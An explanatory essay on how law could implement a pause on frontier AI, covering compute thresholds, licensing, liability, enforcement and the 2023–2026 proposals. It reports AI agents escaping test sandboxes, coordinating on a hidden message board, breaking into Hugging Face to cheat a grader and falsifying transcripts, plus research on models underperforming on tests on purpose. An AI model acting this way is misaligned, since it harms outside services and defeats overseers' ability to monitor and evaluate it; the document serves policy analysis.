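# Liability, licensing and enforcement in proposals to pause frontier AI development

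## What is a pause on frontier AI, and what would the law have to settle?

A pause on frontier AI development is a rule that stops the building of the most capable AI systems for a set time or until set conditions are met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter called for AI laboratories to stop for six months. It returned in 2026 in a bill, a lawsuit and proposals from AI companies. To impose a pause, a statute or treaty has to specify which systems it covers, who may still build them, who pays when something goes wrong, and what happens to a company or country that ignores the rule.

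### Frontier models, compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models that qualified in 2023 no longer do, because newer ones are far more capable.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers first set the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text and correcting the numbers slightly after each error. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. Staff test the result and add safeguards. The company may then release the model, either as a service that runs on machines it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can switch off a service, but it cannot recall published weights. Companies build some models only for internal research,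 and a law that applied only from release would not cover them.

Regulators usually measure models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations. If one specialised AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about a month to train the model.

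Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. The chips are also physical, whereas code and data cost almost nothing to copy. A handful of companies design and make the best chips, and running thousands of them together takes a large building and a great deal of electricity. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, since better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, and a finished model can do more when its operator lets it reason for longer.

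### Four meanings of "pause"

People use the word for at least four different rules, and each leaves the law a different problem.

A fixed-term halt, like the one the 2023 letter asked for, stops specified work until a set date. Such a rule is fairly easy to write because nobody has to judge whether it should end. But a company can easily wait it out by continuing to buy chips and prepare data, then starting training on the day the halt lapses.

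A conditional halt lasts until somebody shows that certain conditions hold. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, proposes one, although headlines tended to call it a ban. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement's brevity probably helped it attract such a wide coalition. It does not name a body to declare a consensus or a test for public buy-in, both of which a law would need.

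A permanent ban has no end date and no exit conditions, though a legislature could repeal it. Such bans usually target superintelligence, so the drafter has to define something that nobody has yet built. A vague definition could cover ordinary products or miss the dangerous ones.

Pacing slows the rate at which models become more capable but lets development continue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Unlike a halt, a pacing rule needs a way to measure how fast capability is rising and a numerical limit on that rate.

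Strictly, a ban and pacing are not pauses, because a ban has no built-in end and pacing never stops the work. But newspapers and politicians treat all three as the same thing, even though supporters of one often oppose another.

### Licence, liability and enforcement

A licence is official permission that a developer must have before training or releasing a model. Liability is the duty to pay for harm. Its two main forms are negligence, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was. Enforcement covers everything done to make people obey a rule, from finding violations to fines, the seizure of equipment, criminal charges and injunctions (court orders to do something or to stop doing it).

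An invented case shows how much liability, licensing and enforcement depend on one another. Country A requires a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Aldmoor, a company there without a licence, secretly trains such a model by renting chips in three data centres under three names and keeping each part of the work below the limit. Months later, the model breaks into hospital payment systems in country B and does $4 billion of damage, far more than the $300 million Aldmoor is worth.

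Aldmoor's lawyers will argue that its training was allowed because no single run crossed the threshold. Whether they win depends on how country A's statute defines a run and whether it adds together work that one company has split up.

The hospitals sue Aldmoor. If the standard is negligence, they must show that Aldmoor was careless, and a breach of the licensing rule would help them a good deal. Under strict liability, they need only show that the model caused the damage. Either way, they can collect at most $300 million, or 7.5 cents on the dollar. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court could award. The prospect of an award does not fully deter such a company.

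Suppose a company and its chips are in country A, and the people it harmed are in country B. A court in B can award damages but depends on A's courts to collect them. Country A can shut the data centres if its officials learn what happened and want to act against a domestic firm over harm to foreigners.

Fixing one part of the scheme makes it rely more on the others. Country A could require insurance for every licence to cover some of the unpaid $3.7 billion, but that would not have reached Aldmoor, which never applied for a licence. Prison sentences might deter its managers more than damages do, but only if they expect somebody to find the training run. Inspectors looking for secret runs need a register of the permitted ones to tell which runs are violations.

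### The main proposals, 2023 to 2026

- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a halt of at least six months on training the most powerful systems.
- In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition that would last until its two conditions were met.
- In September 2026 Amodei published the first pacing essay, a plan for companies and then governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities.
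- The same month brought a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- On November 12, 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.
- On November 30, 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

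### Why the question returned in 2026

Four of those six entries fall within five months of a single event. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, issuing commands to a computer step by step.)

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents got into Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But the sandboxes could reach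 an internal server for installing software. Agents stuck on their tasks left messages for each other on that server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials online. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

They were trying to cheat on the test. Most of them already had the hidden answer but kept attacking because they reasoned that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

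The timing of detection and disclosure matters for designing enforcement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the software server in early July did not understand what the board was. The model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule covering only releases would not apply to it.

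Published accounts differ on the number of agents. Early reports, such as Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), describe a single agent. OpenAI's August account describes many but gives no total. The usual figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. By their count, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI has confirmed the figure of about 700, according to Techzine's *700 OpenAI agents were behind the hacking incident at Hugging Face*, which cites Reuters. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues also found small parts that agents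 had falsified, which is a problem for any system of oversight that relies on logs.

By the end of July OpenAI had acknowledged that the same episode reached four other online services, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". The company had been reporting misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, in research publications. On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more cases and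 introduced a process for reporting such problems internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI still ranks the Hugging Face breach as the most severe of its kind that it has identified.

People can disagree about whether all this argues for a pause. OpenAI reported that the instructions and controls in its public ChatGPT product, which the test left out, can reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also reported that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This evidence, which is the company's own reconstruction, suggests that the remedy is better security at one firm. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, rejects that reading. The first pacing essay concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but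 says that similar, less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's second reason is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. According to the essay, this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their failures, but now thinks extra time would be well spent.

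OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. This was a small conditional halt, in which OpenAI set the conditions and judged when it had met them. In August 2026, CyberScoop reported, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details of the incident, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena. Both steps sought information and did not order the company to stop training.

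## What did the 2023 call for a pause leave open?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

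During the halt, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Developers would also work with policymakers to set up:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for recognising synthetic content and tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
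- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter covers all of this in one sentence and does not describe how any of it would work.

The letter also left its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", vague. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, whose work the letter cites, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some amount, but it gave no figure. OpenAI had not published the amount used for GPT-4, so a regulator would have needed it from the company before telling other developers what the limit was.

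The test for ending the pause was also unclear. The protocols had to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial. A footnote cites the OECD AI Principles as legal precedent, but these say systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That test is probably easier to pass, since it allows some real risks if they are reasonable. The institute did not say who would apply either test.

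### The recommendations of April 2023

Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gave governments seven recommendations. The letter's pause was to last at least six months, but the paper describes a halt until laboratories have protocols that meet the reasonable-doubt standard, which could take far longer.

The institute proposed that independent auditors examine general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Before deployment, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor. To get one, it would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose those that remained. The institute suggested building on the European Union's draft AI Act, but left open who would accredit the auditors, who would pay them and which results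 should cause a model to fail. The requirement applied only at deployment, so models kept for internal research would have been exempt.

The recommendation on compute came closest to a licence for training. Governments would let a company use large amounts of specialised computing power only after it had completed a comprehensive risk assessment. They would monitor data centres, and chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. The paper doesn't specify how much computing power would trigger the assessment. It also asks only for the "completion" of an assessment and gives nobody the power to reject one, so a company could in principle have reported grave risks and still been given access.

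**Agencies.** The institute adopted a 2021 blueprint by Anton Korinek, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The blueprint proposes a national agency that would define which systems it oversees, require impact assessments, audit companies and publish its findings. The agency would have enforcement authority, but the blueprint does not specify penalties or whether the agency could stop a training run. The institute added a duty to keep records of safety incidents.

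The paper is most specific about liability. Developers of general-purpose AI, and of systems likely to serve critical functions, would be strictly liable for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. If a developer had authorised another company to deploy its system, even implicitly, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full damages from either. This helps when the developer can pay and the deployer cannot. It would not have helped Aldmoor's victims, and the paper does not call for mandatory insurance. Nor does it explain who could sue for harm to "society". Another passage would make companies pay for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which suggests negligence rather than strict liability.

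**Leaks, research and content.** The other three recommendations matter less for a pause because none of them limits training. Governments would require watermarks in AI models, so that a developer could trace a leaked copy. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked the month before, and Meta could not find out who leaked it. Governments would also spend more on safety research. The paper gives no total, but proposes reserving at least 25% of any national AI laboratories' resources for it. New standards would help people recognise synthetic media, and chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human.

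The institute wanted all countries to adopt auditing rules and set up national agencies, and eventually to coordinate through an international body. It did not list the countries whose participation was essential or propose any consequence for those that stayed out. It conceded that governments might not manage all this in six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started.

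### The Brookings critique

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* criticized the letter's fallback, a moratorium imposed by the US government. According to the commentary, no federal or state body had clear legal authority to order one. The Federal Trade Commission exists partly to protect competition, yet it would have been telling companies to stop competing. Congress has wider powers, but Brookings expected a court challenge to any moratorium, even one passed by Congress. One ground would be the First Amendment, which protects the receipt of information as well as speech. On that basis, a company may have a right to train a model on data it gathered lawfully, an argument Brookings called good but untested. Congress could pass a statute to supply the missing authority, but the statute could not override a constitutional right.

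A pause also looked hard to enforce. Brookings ruled out Prohibition-style raids and thought the government lacked the staff and technology to check compliance across the country. That left self-reporting, in which companies and universities would certify that they were not doing prohibited work, but the government had no easy way to list the organizations that would have to certify. Brookings argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward.

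Brookings contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to handle and useful for little else, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses. The claim that computing power is easy to get was weak even in 2023. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that training a model like GPT-4 took months on thousands of specialised chips from a highly centralised supply chain. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development that relies on thousands of chips would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has managed.

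Those substantial preparations include secure, affordable ways for inspectors to check hardware without exposing private information, and a basic inspection system that governments could quickly expand. Neither was in place in spring 2023, so Brookings was right about an immediate moratorium. Its point about lawful uses also stands, because an inspector who finds ten thousand AI chips still has to learn what they are computing, whereas centrifuges are suspicious in themselves.

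Other open questions in the commentary were how the law would measure a system's size, who would measure it, and whether companies could get round the wording. If a moratorium covered only the training of large systems, researchers could keep developing methods that make smaller ones just as powerful. As the six months ran out, some people would want to extend the moratorium, others would want to lift it entirely, and others would want different rules, which would make it hard for companies to plan hiring and investment.

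### The forum debate of September 2023

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, hosted a debate on pausing AI. The participants generally took the dangers of AI seriously. Yet the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the simple six-month halt. He reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the halt might have affected the leading company very little.

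In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim agreed that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one. He proposed a moratorium by international agreement that would allow existing models to stay in use and academic research on them to continue. Standards for future models would ban unacceptable ones, require approval for high-risk ones, and let developers deploy low-risk ones freely. The bans would have no end date, but regulators could relax them for a type of system once experts agreed that it was safe.

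Manheim also wanted countries to act before any treaty. Developers would register models larger than GPT-3, with details of the training data and the capabilities they expected. Until clearer rules existed, developers, application providers and users would be jointly and severally liable for misuse, copyright violation and illegal discrimination. Every country would also pass a law that, from 2025, banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. No such regulator existed, so the law, read literally, would have stopped all larger models until governments created one. This would have given companies a reason to want a regulator. Manheim left the hardest choices to negotiators, including which models belong in which group, and admitted that it was unclear how a developer would show that a system was low-risk.

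In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. She began with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as intended. Researchers make progress by testing ideas on capable models, she argued, and a pause would confine them to GPT-4, which they could already align "pretty well". Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose system to study, and in her view they achieved little. In his case for pacing, Amodei agrees with her about 2023 but not about 2026, which makes her argument one about when to pause. Alexander described a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI becomes dangerous, but its supporters have to recognise that moment when it comes.

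Belrose also argued that if chips keep improving while training is on hold, companies can make a sudden leap when the pause ends, a problem known as overhang. She expected the computing power that a given sum buys to double every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years but only about 15% greater after six months. Companies could add to this by stockpiling chips, but the objection is still much stronger against a decade-long pause than against the one in the letter.

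She also predicted that illegal laboratories would evade a pause by renting hardware in countries without one, and that the least cautious researchers would go to work for employers there. She expected legal laboratories to build models with fewer parameters (weights) than GPT-4 that used those parameters more efficiently. This second loophole exists only if the law measures size by parameters, so a better definition could close it. Any one country would find it harder to stop laboratories from renting hardware abroad.

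In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Manheim called much of this a straw man. He wrote that he was proposing national measures leading to international regulation, not a temporary halt in a few countries. Belrose replied that calling a measure a stop-gap does not bring about a global agreement. She opposed a global pause even if it could work, because she thought it would probably require a form of world government. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if the effort succeeded, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. These were rough personal estimates, and her conclusion depends heavily on them. Manheim objected that success could mean anything from a world body with military powers to an ordinary treaty with inspections. Alexander thought it "silly" to worry about dictatorship, since global treaties usually fail because countries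 do not sign them or because they do not work.

Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, argued that no very powerful and immediately useful technology had been effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim offered two counterexamples, the bans on ozone-destroying CFCs and on human cloning, but admitted that neither matched AI exactly. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued.

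In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) worried that a pause might never end. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett knew of no way to prove that an AI system is safe, because the system might hide its intentions. He doubted that anyone could supply such proof within decades if the law required it. The reasonable-doubt standard could therefore turn a six-month pause into an indefinite one without any legislature voting for that.

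Barnett also expected a long pause to become harder to enforce. If a ban on chip production made computing 11 times more expensive, and prices then halved every two to three years, they would return to their old level in seven to ten years. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that rate, the same result would take roughly one ten-thousandth of the computing power after a decade. Eventually a government would have to watch a great many small computers, and Barnett thought that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

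### Objections to the letter's priorities

Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong harms. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose research the letter cited, accused the institute of dwelling on imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies accountable for their products' outputs.

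Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, noted that a pause on new models does nothing about the harm from those already in use. They cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 articles it had drafted with an automated tool. They recommended product-safety and consumer-protection rules suited to each use of AI. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology, since a GPT-3-class model could already run on a 2020 laptop. But that was an older, weaker kind of model, and the letter targeted systems more powerful than GPT-4.

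The institute replied in its FAQ that it also cared about present harms and that the two concerns were compatible. They are compatible in law, because a legislature can make companies liable for existing products whether or not it limits the training of future models.

### No pause took place

The laboratories did not agree to a pause, no government imposed one, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. The campaign had more influence on later proposals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Developing possible AI rules for the US*, several proposals in Congress have reflected the recommendations of April 2023.

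Many of the objections were about missing detail, and a longer document could have answered them. A statute can set a threshold, create an agency and specify what happens when the pause expires. Customer checks by chip sellers and cloud companies would produce much of the list that Brookings thought would be so difficult to compile. In its 2024 recommendations on the US Senate's plans for AI, the Future of Life Institute filled some of the gaps itself. It asked for a central federal authority, whistleblower protection, and several thresholds, any one of which would bring a system under extra scrutiny. It also proposed treating some AI development as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a legal category that carries strict liability.

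Other objections apply to any pause, however well drafted. A pause would delay useful applications, such as the new drugs and cheaper legal help that Brookings mentioned. In the United States it would face a constitutional challenge. It would not bind countries that refuse to join, and it would keep safety researchers from studying stronger models. How much most of these objections matter depends on how long the pause lasts. The institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it also conceded that the work planned for the pause would "undoubtedly take longer".

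## Which systems and activities would a pause cover?

The 2023 letter asked companies only to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which is a vague threshold. A statute must list exactly which activities have to stop and set a precise measure for determining which systems it covers.

### Training, release and internal use

Most proposals start with new training runs. Stopping a run prevents a dangerous model from existing, and a big run uses thousands of chips for weeks, which gives inspectors something to look for. But during such a pause, companies could keep improving the models they already have. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equal after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The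 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

A ban that also covered further training would close that gap, but developers use the same methods to fix security flaws and to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. An exemption for safety work would be hard to enforce, because one run can make a model both safer and more capable. The drafter could instead cover only further training above a set size. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties once its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so another company could use about 1.3 × 10^25 to improve it before the rule applied, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole new model.

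A ban on release is the easiest to enforce, because a release is hard to keep secret. It matters most for published weights, which nobody can recall. But developers could still run their strongest models internally. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the same index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.

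To cover unreleased models, a pause would have to restrict how companies use them internally. A total ban on internal use would also end safety research, because testing a model means running it. An exemption for tests would have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they were being tested at the time. The rule would therefore have to specify how a company may run a test, including how well it must isolate the model and who must monitor the test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is much less restrictive. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

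### A freeze on data centres

A pause can also apply to buildings. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March as S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work on half-built sites. His office described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

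A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Because this second test does not require any AI use, a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would fall under the moratorium even if it never ran an AI model.

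The freeze would last until Congress passed one or more laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public. Under these laws, new data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and nearby communities could refuse them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the freeze. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI use to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has them all, so the bill would in effect ban nearly all AI chip exports.

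The bill's main gap is that existing sites could keep running. At the speeds in the earlier example, 10,000 chips perform 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in about ten months. The leading companies already have far more chips than that. A freeze would stop their supply of computing power from growing, and Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So the bill would probably slow progress over several years, but it would not stop any training run that existing sites can handle or slow the search for methods that need fewer chips.

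### Compute thresholds in current law

A pause could use the same training thresholds as existing laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may argue otherwise. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26. Neither law prohibits training models above its threshold, but their developers have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

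There are two common ways to estimate the figure. A developer who knows the model can use the rule of six operations per weight per token. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported. An inspector who can see only the hardware can use another formula:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

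A run of 60 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, performs about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The California and EU laws both add up the computation used in the stages of a model's training. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, and the EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

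By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 training operations. It estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10^25, and that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, which is also well above California's threshold.

On December 4, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took far fewer. People had assumed that the best models of 2026 would all be above that threshold. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic did not say which models are above or below the threshold. In a reply to the Shortform post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it and that several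 Opus models are below it.

As a result, some of the year's leading models do not meet California's definition of a frontier model. Kaplan goes further and argues that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

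### How a fixed threshold ages

Better methods steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the requirement for language models halved about every eight months. If *h* is the halving time in months, a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need

10^25 × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

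operations *t* months from now. Two years at eight months per halving is three halvings, so the requirement falls to 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the threshold. The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% range runs from 5 to 14 months, which puts the answer anywhere between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. Progress may also be faster now that AI helps with the research. A halving time of four months would bring the figure down to 1.6 × 10^23.

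The fall in cost matters as much as the fall in operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. Two years later, training an equally capable model costs about $1.7 million, even if chips get no cheaper. Far more companies, universities and criminal groups can afford that.

A legislature can let another body lower the compute threshold. The European Commission may amend the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027. But each reduction extends the rules to more developers, many of them working on ordinary products, and requires regulators to monitor smaller clusters of chips. Some treaty drafts would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods.

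Computation after training is a separate problem, because neither law's threshold counts the longer reasoning or repeated attempts that an operator can run on a finished model. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight. With a model of 100 billion weights, 10,000 agents that each produce a million tokens use about 2 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of a 10^25 training run. An operator can therefore multiply what a model accomplishes with very little computation compared with the legal threshold. A limit on running models would have to cover a data centre's total use, where a bank's customer-service system and thousands of hacking agents may look much alike.

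### Defining systems by what they can do

A law could target dangerous abilities directly. Any ban on superintelligence, including the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has to do this to some extent, because superintelligence is defined by ability.

Developers already run tests of this kind under their own safety policies. They name an unacceptable ability in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training create biological weapons. One way to test for this ability, described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is to have novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. If 5% succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, a statute would still have to specify whether that increase is too large.

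Trials with human subjects are slow, so developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't learned the answer key can't score much above 93%, and a law that applied only to models scoring at least 95% would never cover it.

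The index in Kaplan's figures is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which avoids this by combining many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it, and a stronger model should score higher. Developers can add harder benchmarks as models approach top scores on the old ones, and a model does not have to be tested on every benchmark. But the result is an average, so a model with a modest overall score could still be exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

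All such rules depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that testing was not on track to support them. One reason is that models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and a document explaining the consequences of their score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when a high score had no bad consequences, but only 34% when a score above 50% would lead developers to remove some of its abilities.

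A legal limit on ability creates much the same situation, because a high score has unwelcome consequences. Only a good result is conclusive, since a model that has an ability can still score poorly. Evaluators can reduce the problem by training a copy of the model on the task, which tends to bring out hidden ability, or by disguising the test. Tests are getting harder to disguise. In Anthropic's own audit, Fable 5.2 scored highest for awareness of being tested among the four recent Claude models compared.

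### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This measure doesn't depend on the size of a training run or a list of abilities. Under the plan, each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

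Suppose a model gave four tokens of real text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 before seeing them. These are 1/2 raised to the powers 1, 2, 1 and 3. The average of the powers, 1.75, is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. Its perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so on average its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a loss of 1.25 and a perplexity of about 2.4.

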